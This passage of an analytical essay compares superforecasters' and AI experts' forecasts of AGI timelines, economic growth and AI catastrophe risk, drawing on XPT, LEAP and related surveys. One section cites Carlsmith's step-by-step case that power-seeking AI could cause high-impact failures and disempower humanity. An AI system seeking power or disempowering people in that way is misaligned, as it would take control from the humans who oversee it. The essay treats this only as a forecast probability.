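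The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of his probability for outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good, which is a strong objection. Uncertainty is a reason to distrust a detailed story of disaster, but it doesn't show that people will be safe. Blake's best defense is that humanity has survived many surprises, though never one from something more intelligent than itself.

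### The next thousand years

The groups came much closer together when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The list included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a median life evaluation below 4. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance that AI would cause none of these in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 60%. That leaves 30% and 40% for severe harm. They disagreed about when it would happen:

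| When AI causes severe harm | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The concerned group thought the danger was mostly in this century, and that if we got through it we would probably be safe. The skeptics thought severe harm was more likely in the 22nd century than in this one. James, a skeptic, said his view of the danger would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because he thought it would take longer for AGI to arrive, then to develop goals that conflict with ours, and then to kill everyone.

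The totals are similar partly because the list mixes very different harms, so they don't show that the two groups disagree only about timing. Before 2100, nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% comes from low life evaluation, and less than a tenth of a percentage point comes from extinction. Extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's probability, going by its median for each harm. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so the skeptics' 30% may consist mostly of misery and the concerned group's 40% mostly of death. The two groups agreed that AI could eventually do great damage, but not necessarily that it would kill everyone.

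### Would an economic boom settle the argument?

If the groups disagreed only about timing, learning that AI had transformed the economy early should bring them together. FRI asked how likely it was that world economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, and their highest answer, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest.

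FRI then asked each person how the answer would change their estimate of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said transformative growth would raise it, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group was split six to five, with the majority saying growth would lower the danger.

Vincent, a concerned participant, thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI had much in common. He put the probability of catastrophe at 60% if the growth happened and about 14% if it didn't. Stella, also concerned, put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. FRI's definition of the growth excluded anything produced by AI that humans didn't control, so Stella would see the growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful systems.

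Stella's answer shows how learning whether the growth happens could widen the disagreement. She gave the growth a 52% chance, and her overall estimate of catastrophe was 10%. A hypothetical skeptic who gave the growth a 2% chance, and catastrophe a 0.1% chance whether or not the growth happened, would start 9.9 percentage points away from her. The gap would shrink to less than 1 point if the growth happened and widen to 19.7 points if it didn't.

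Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the cases using the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives about a 13% chance of growth here. The expected gap is then 0.13 × 0.9 + 0.87 × 19.7, or about 17 points, much wider than the original 9.9.

FRI measured distance differently in its results and found a milder form of the same effect. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to increase their disagreement by about 5%. The effect depends partly on the wording, since Stella's view came from the rule about human control. Another participant, Xander, lowered his estimate partly because a year of such growth would mean humanity had already survived very advanced AI for that long.

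The skeptics thought 15% growth very unlikely, but that isn't why they thought catastrophe unlikely. Four of them wouldn't change their estimate of catastrophe if growth reached that level. Of the two skeptics for whom the question mattered most, Ash would go from 0.1% to 0.5%, still far below the concerned group's 20%, and Dean would go down from 1% to 0.7%.

### How much of the risk gap do timelines explain?

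In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI domain experts put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they supposed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, which raises it to 1.52% or a little higher.

In the follow-up survey the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. For their overall estimate to be 0.38%, the chance of extinction without AGI by 2070 must be *s*, where

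0.13 × 1.52% + 0.87 × *s* = 0.38%,

so *s* is about 0.21%. If the superforecasters had instead accepted the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and kept everything else the same, their estimate would have been 0.20 × 1.52% + 0.80 × 0.21%, or about 0.47%. The table gives the same calculation for transformative AI under the growth test.

| | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' probability | 13% | 3.8% |
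| AI domain experts' probability | 20% | 15% |
| Superforecasters' extinction estimate | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| The same estimate with the experts' timeline | 0.47% | 0.51% |
| Share of the gap to 3% that this closes | 3.5% | 5% |

Earlier timelines alone would therefore explain about one twentieth of the gap or less. If the superforecasters' estimate rose fivefold instead of fourfold, the shares would be about 5% and 7%. Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have reached only about 1.5%, half the experts' figure, closing about 44% of the gap in percentage points.

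This calculation is rough because it uses group medians, and it works only with a strict definition of AGI, such as the one in the follow-up survey. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' forecasts implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2070. An event with a 50% chance cannot quadruple the overall risk, because the half of cases where it happens would alone contribute twice the overall estimate.

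Timelines account for even less of the disagreement in the 2023 study. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's estimate of that risk by its probability of powerful AI by 2100 gives the risk once such AI exists. The result is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned, almost exactly the original gap. However, the 2100 question doesn't show whether the skeptics expected powerful AI in 2050 or 2095, and a late date would leave little time for a catastrophe this century.

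A separate exercise described in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for catastrophe by 2070 into a series of steps, and superforecasters then put their own probabilities on them. They gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, hardly a late forecast. But they were far below Carlsmith on the final steps:

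| Step, if the earlier ones happen | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cause high-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| The failures lead to human disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Overall probability by 2070 | 1% | 5% |

The largest ratio is on disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the superforecasters' three steps gives 0.5%, which is below their overall 1% even without the earlier steps. Combining medians may explain this, or people may give lower numbers when they judge an argument step by step. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Like the 2023 skeptics, they seem to have thought that much of the danger would come long after AGI.

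### Two later tests

In 2025 METR and FRI ran a pilot survey that separated progress in AI from its effects on society. They asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. They measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both the extra computation that developers use and the savings from better algorithms. A threefold acceleration meant as much growth in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

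The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR and FRI then asked both groups to suppose that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow than about when powerful AI would arrive. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities if AI progress sped up threefold or tenfold, but they stayed far apart.

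One reason is that the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, whereas the superforecasters were divided. The superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. They have a strong case on energy, since doubling consumption in a year would mean adding as much supply as the whole world uses now. Their doubts about disasters are harder to justify by physical limits, because a disaster needs much less construction. METR treats the results as only suggestive because the study had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

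The larger test, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), is about economic growth in the United States. It compared the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so the groups thought AI would raise growth. But an economy takes about 28 years to double at 2.5% a year, compared with five years at 15%. On this measure, both the AI experts and the superforecasters expected strong AI and a fairly ordinary economy, at least in the near term.

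Karger and colleagues also found in the paper that most of the experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve. The sample is much larger than in the 2023 study or the METR pilot, and FRI didn't choose these people for their extreme views on danger. But the result is about the economy, so it doesn't show whether experts disagree about extinction for the same reason.

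### Late capability or slow transformation?

The 2023 skeptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, but they thought it would transform the world slowly. They gave only a 2% chance that it would produce 15% growth by 2070. Slow adoption was part of the reason, but probably a minor one. If they put 90% on powerful AI existing by 2100 and about 20% on it existing without being widely deployed, that leaves up to 70% for powerful AI that is widely used. They must therefore have expected that people would usually stay in charge even if AI was widely used.

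The answer is more mixed for the XPT superforecasters of 2022. They expected capability later than the AI experts did, but their forecasts for the tournament's four tests still implied a 66% chance of advanced AI by 2070, compared with 3.8% for transformative growth. They expected advanced AI within a few decades and the transformation much later, if ever.

The superforecasters could be wrong about AI's capabilities but right that the economy will change slowly. That would happen if AI passed difficult tests decades before they predicted while growth stayed near 2.5% through the 2030s.

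## Which group has forecast AI better so far?

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-range questions now have answers. On four questions about AI, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. How much these results should change anyone's trust in either group depends partly on how much earlier evidence there was, and there was very little for forecasts about technology decades ahead.

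### What the superforecasters' record covers

Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public on Good Judgment Open. Over six years, both groups forecast the same 108 questions about elections, economic policy, COVID-19 and other world events, which were open for 214 days on average. Karvetski compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day, so neither group had more recent news than the other.

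The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.166, compared with 0.259 for the public and 0.5 for answering 50% every time. The superforecasters' probabilities were off by 1.4 percentage points on average, and the public's by 6.8. Up to 300 days before the answer was known, the superforecasters' average error was smaller than the public's was 30 days before.

These results are impressive, but Good Judgment Inc., which published them, sells superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters were also compared with people who had mostly answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, not with specialists. Karvetski does report that superforecasters in the original tournament were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, but those forecasts were also about world events due within months.

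When the public was completely wrong, the superforecasters were less wrong but still surprised. This is relevant to AI, where the outcomes surprised nearly everyone. On the days when the public got the worst possible score of 2, the superforecasters averaged 1.22, which is the score of someone who put 78% on the wrong answer.

The evidence on long-range technology forecasts is thin and discouraging. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which about 38% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. These figures are hard to interpret because, as *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* points out, past forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who gave each of 100 ideas a 14% chance, and saw 14 of them come true, would be well calibrated.

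### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A better test comes from the same Tetlock project that found experts struggled to beat simple statistical models. In 1988 and 1997, some participants also forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years away, and the last of those questions resolved in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which national borders would change.

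Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the version used above, and lower is still better. The scores are averages over all three periods.

| Subject | Experts on the subject | Other participants | Share of cases with a change in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

The nuclear experts did better than the generalists. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Their advantage didn't come simply from expecting nuclear weapons to spread everywhere. The border experts had no advantage over the generalists, and accuracy on borders fell about two and a half times faster than accuracy on nuclear weapons as the dates got further away.

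Tetlock and colleagues also compared everyone with a formula that always forecast the base rate, meaning the actual frequency of change over each period. This gave the formula an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 could have known that frequency. The nuclear experts still beat it, and on borders both the experts and the generalists did. The XPT teams' strongest argument for late AI also started from a base rate, drawn from decades of failure. That is a sensible starting point, but well-informed people can sometimes improve on a base rate, even over 25 years.

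The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. The generalists were educated professionals, not superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI has changed quickly since 2022.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says the scant evidence on long-range forecasting is consistent with trusting superforecasters over specialists. Part of that evidence comes from a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. The higher end of their estimates added up to 5.4 attacks. This bears on whether specialists exaggerate dangers, not on whether they can predict how fast a technology will improve. Expertise seems to help with forecasting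 some subjects and not others, so judging who forecasts AI better requires evidence from AI forecasts.

### The first 38 answers

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, which covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A gap that size separates an average forecaster from one at about the 57th percentile.

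Superforecasters and experts tied, and both groups were fairly skilled. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individuals in both groups still failed to beat two simple methods. If a test score rose from 30% to 40% last year, the "no change" method predicts 40% for next year and the trend method predicts 50%. The methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. For the same reason, the overall score is a poor measure of who would notice a sudden change.

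The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% and it happens, their Brier scores are 1.28, 0.50 and 0.08, which average 0.62, while the median forecast of 50% scores 0.50. Both results are the same if the event doesn't happen. The median does better because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining forecasts helped most when predicting 25 years ahead, which is one reason to compare the groups' median dates for advanced AI instead of any one person's.

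Even the median forecasts were only slightly more accurate than assuming no change, and there was no sign that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Combining forecasts can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares, and nearly everyone made the same mistake about AI.

### Faster AI and slower climate technology

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

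| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better, but still gave them only about a one-in-four chance on average. The two groups had hardly differed about where the first three benchmarks would stand in 2030, so they apparently disagreed about how soon the high scores would come.

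On climate technology both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Here the experts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

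The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, rather than because they knew something the superforecasters didn't. Two subjects are too few to tell. Still, the record on AI matters more than the record on hydrogen for predicting when AGI will arrive.

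### How much the AI results should count

The evidence from these four questions can be expressed as a ratio. If one forecaster gave an event a 25% chance, another gave it 10%, and it happened, the evidence favors the first forecaster by 2.5 to 1. Multiplying a reader's prior odds that the first forecaster is the better guide by this ratio gives the new odds.

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favor. The ratios for the individual questions can't be multiplied to get 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1, because the outcomes weren't independent. All four questions measured whether language models were getting better at reasoning and recalling facts, so a single mistaken belief, that progress was about to slow down, would produce all four misses.

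If the four outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, would happen only when the other three did, so the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold. The superforecasters gave that 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor. The outcomes could arguably also count as two surprises, since the Olympiad result came after developers had adopted new training methods. Treating the three benchmarks as one closely linked surprise gives 21.4 ÷ 7.2, or 3 to 1, and multiplying that by the Olympiad's 3.7 gives 11 to 1.

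The table shows how each ratio would change two people's views. Marta starts by thinking the two groups are equally likely to be better at forecasting AI. Tom trusts the superforecasters' general record and starts at 3 to 1 in their favor.

| How the outcomes are counted | Weight for the experts | Marta's new confidence in the experts | Tom's new confidence in the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surprise, using the average | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 45% |
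| One surprise, as closely linked as possible | 3.7 to 1 | 79% | 55% |
| Two separate surprises | 11 to 1 | 92% | 79% |
| Four separate surprises | 65 to 1 | 98% | 96% |

The lower rows overstate the case for the experts. The experts were also closer on the cost of the largest AI experiment, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because those forecasts came from the same expectation of a slowdown. A ratio of around 3 or 4 to 1 in the experts' favor seems fair. It should move someone like Marta a good way towards the experts and leave someone like Tom roughly undecided.

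That evidence is about the next two or three years of AI, while the fourteen-year gap is between forecasts that look decades ahead. A group can underestimate early progress and still be right that the final steps will take a long time. But the superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed much more about the years before 2030 than about the years after 2050, so these questions test the period where they were furthest apart.

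An average accuracy score can hide this sort of evidence. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to what happened, and the experts gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores would be 1.91 and 1.67, both close to the worst possible score of 2. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 3.77 and 2.45.

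Tetlock and colleagues give a similar warning about nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been, they would have scored worse. Forecasters who give low probabilities to dramatic events will usually look good, and a long quiet period can't show whether their probabilities were too low.

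### Whether forecasters still underestimate AI

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and forecasters may have learned from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with what had happened about a year later:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
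| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected large jumps on every test. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

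Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, found no overall bias in the forecasts when it pooled the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, and the XPT participants' misses may have depended heavily on when they answered. Both studies report a single forecast for all participants, so we can't tell from them whether experts or superforecasters learned faster.

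### Accurate forecasters didn't agree about the danger

FRI hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would indicate whose long-range estimates to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates. FRI split the participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

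This means the superforecasters can't argue that better forecasters worry less about AI, and the experts can't argue that the people who understood AI's progress worry more. It also weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring. The people who best predicted everyone else's answers gave lower risk estimates, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, but the people who best predicted real events didn't tend to give lower ones.

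The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. The accuracy scores came from 38 questions, most of them about subjects other than AI, so they are a weak measure of how well participants understood AI. With at most 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so FRI could easily have missed a weak connection. FRI also compared accuracy with beliefs about danger, not with expected dates for AGI, so a finding that more accurate people expected AGI earlier wouldn't contradict its results.

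### The questions that are still open

The question that produced the fourteen-year gap, on when "advanced AI" would arrive, was still unresolved when FRI published its 2025 scoring. To resolve it, a single system has to meet all four criteria. The leading models almost certainly meet one of them, answering questions well in many fields, since they have scored above 90% on MMLU. Judging by their results on real software, they probably also meet the one on interview-level programming, but they would need to be tested on the APPS problems that the question names. SWE-bench Verified isn't a perfect substitute, because an OpenAI audit released in February 2026 found that some of its tests reject correct solutions.

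Good results elsewhere are weaker evidence for the other two criteria. Somebody has to demonstrate that an AI meets the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion, and some XPT forecasters warned that this might be nobody's priority. The two-hour adversarial Turing test requires willing judges and human opponents, and judges might still recognize a model as an AI in a long conversation even if it does very well on written exams.

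If a developer showed before 2029 that one system met all four criteria, the date would be earlier than both groups' ranges. Each range starts at the year by which the group gave a 5% chance, which was 2029 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters. A date in the early 2030s would fall within the experts' range but before the superforecasters'.

FRI will score the next large set of questions in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI domain experts who answered gave it 9%. If he affirms it, the evidence will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99 ÷ 91), because both groups thought that outcome likely. Four more years without AGI would barely reduce the lead that the experts gained on the benchmarks.

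The 2030 set also includes questions about US spending on computing research, the share of people in richer countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These questions, unlike the benchmarks, can test the superforecasters' other main belief, that the economy would change slowly even if AI improved quickly.

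## Do superforecasters still expect AI later than experts do?

On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. In the survey's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the 2022 XPT, the superforecasters had put advanced AI fourteen years later than the AI experts did.

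The Forecasting Research Institute has published results from two more waves since then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which closed on 7 July 2026. Neither gives a new date for AGI, so the spring figures are the most recent.

### Who answers LEAP

LEAP is a three-year survey that goes out about once a month. Murphy and colleagues put the panel at 339 experts, and about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public also take part. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

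More than half of those experts were therefore economists or policy researchers, whereas the XPT's 2046 date came from nine AI specialists. LEAP's median is less sensitive to any one person's answer, but it also reflects the views of a different kind of expert. LEAP's panelists also spend less time on their forecasts: half finish a survey in 44 minutes or less, while the XPT's participants could argue for four months.

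LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. When a group's median moves, FRI can check whether its members changed their minds or different people replied.

### What the 2026 answers imply about late arrival

LEAP's dates all assume that the panel will recognize AGI before 2100. On that assumption, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that the assumption holds splits the forecast into five equal parts:

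| When most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts' overall chance |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2039 | 20% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 20% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% |

The experts therefore put 60% on arrival after 2050 or never, and 40% on arrival after 2065 or never. For the superforecasters, FRI's article gives only the middle year, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. If the yearly chance they assign is constant from then until 2100, they would put about 44% on arrival by 2050 and 56% on later or never.

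The next table compares these figures with the XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI domain experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI after 2050 or never | 79.5% | about 56% | 54% | 60% |
| AGI after 2100 or never | 25% | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Yearly chance up to 2050 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
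| Yearly chance, 2051 to 2100 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters' yearly chance of AGI before 2050 almost tripled, while their yearly chance after 2050 hardly changed. In 2022 the two groups disagreed mostly about the years before 2050, and the gap closed for that period. The experts gave almost the same chance of AGI before 2050 in both years, although the experts and the definition of AGI were different.

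These conversions are only illustrative, because they combine group medians. Suppose the panel had three members. The first gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. The second gives 80% and 50%, and the third gives 50% and 70%. Their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 35%, so the true median is 35%. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. The method is exact only if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest.

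### From the 2025 waves to 2026

In the 2025 waves, superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports this pattern in the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, and in earlier waves.

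The differences between the superforecasters and the experts were small. The median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. FRI also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The experts' median was 2032 and the superforecasters' was 2033. For 2040, the superforecasters expected 10% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies to have up to a year of experience, and the experts expected 7.8%.

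A separate survey from around the same time, which Karger and colleagues used to study AI's economic effects, found a clearer difference. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the superforecasters leaned towards slower AI progress by 2030, while the AI experts and the public thought rapid progress somewhat more likely. The AI experts were 27 industry specialists and 25 policy experts, so economists did not influence their answer.

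By the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had come to expect two milestones sooner than its experts did. One was AGI, and the other was an AI model succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. For the software milestone, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The experts' forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks is hard to reconcile with another of their answers. When the survey opened, the best model could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter more doublings, so if the experts meant the middle of 2030, they expected the doubling time to rise to nearly three years. The superforecasters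 also expected a slowdown after 2026, but a milder one, with a doubling time of a little over a year.

Nothing in these answers suggests that the typical expert had a reason to expect a sudden slowdown in 2027, though one is possible. It seems more likely that many people answered the two questions without comparing them.

### Why the gap closed

The best evidence that superforecasters changed their minds comes from a question that LEAP asked twice. Panelists rated the impact AI will have by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10. A 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth:

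| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The people were the same, so new members can't explain the change. Between the first wave and the eighth, the superforecasters' most common choice for the most likely level rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

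About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The superforecasters still expected slightly less impact than the experts did, even though their median date for AGI was three years earlier. As in 2022, they seem to have thought strong AI would change the world less than experts expected.

FRI has no equivalent comparison for AGI dates, so we can't say how much of the fourteen-year gap closed because superforecasters changed their minds. Some of it probably closed because LEAP's experts are a broader group. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the four expert professions in the first three waves, which suggests that including economists and policy researchers didn't make the median much later. But the XPT's experts were unusual in ways other than profession, since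 many had links to effective altruism.

LEAP's experts appear less worried than the XPT's. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The XPT's domain experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress. Published AI researchers, however, have become more worried. Portfolio reports that their median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey.

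Those researchers gave 2042 as the even-odds year for machines that can do every task, whereas the answers from LEAP's superforecasters imply a year in the mid-2050s for AGI. That gap is roughly as long as the one in 2022, even though the researchers answered sixteen months before the superforecasters did and about a harder achievement. But the researchers also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and their date for automating every occupation was 2098. Superforecasters now agree with LEAP's broad group of experts, and whether they agree with AI researchers depends on which of the researchers' answers one uses.

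The definition of AGI probably didn't close the gap. LEAP's definition is demanding. It requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But stricter definitions didn't bring the groups together in 2022. When FRI asked the XPT's participants about AI that could cheaply replace human labor, superforecasters expected it nearly thirty years later than experts did.

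### Smaller harms

In the ninth wave, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on one question about AI's dangers. FRI asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

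This doesn't show that superforecasters now share the fear of extinction. An AI error that caused one serious train crash could meet the test, and panelists most often mentioned cyberattacks and mistakes in critical infrastructure. FRI's article gives no superforecaster median for the much larger catastrophe, so we can't tell whether the gap on that question has closed.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

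Many of LEAP's early forecasts about AI were too low. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of them with what has happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he also had his own forecasts to check. The table combines his figures with FRI's.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
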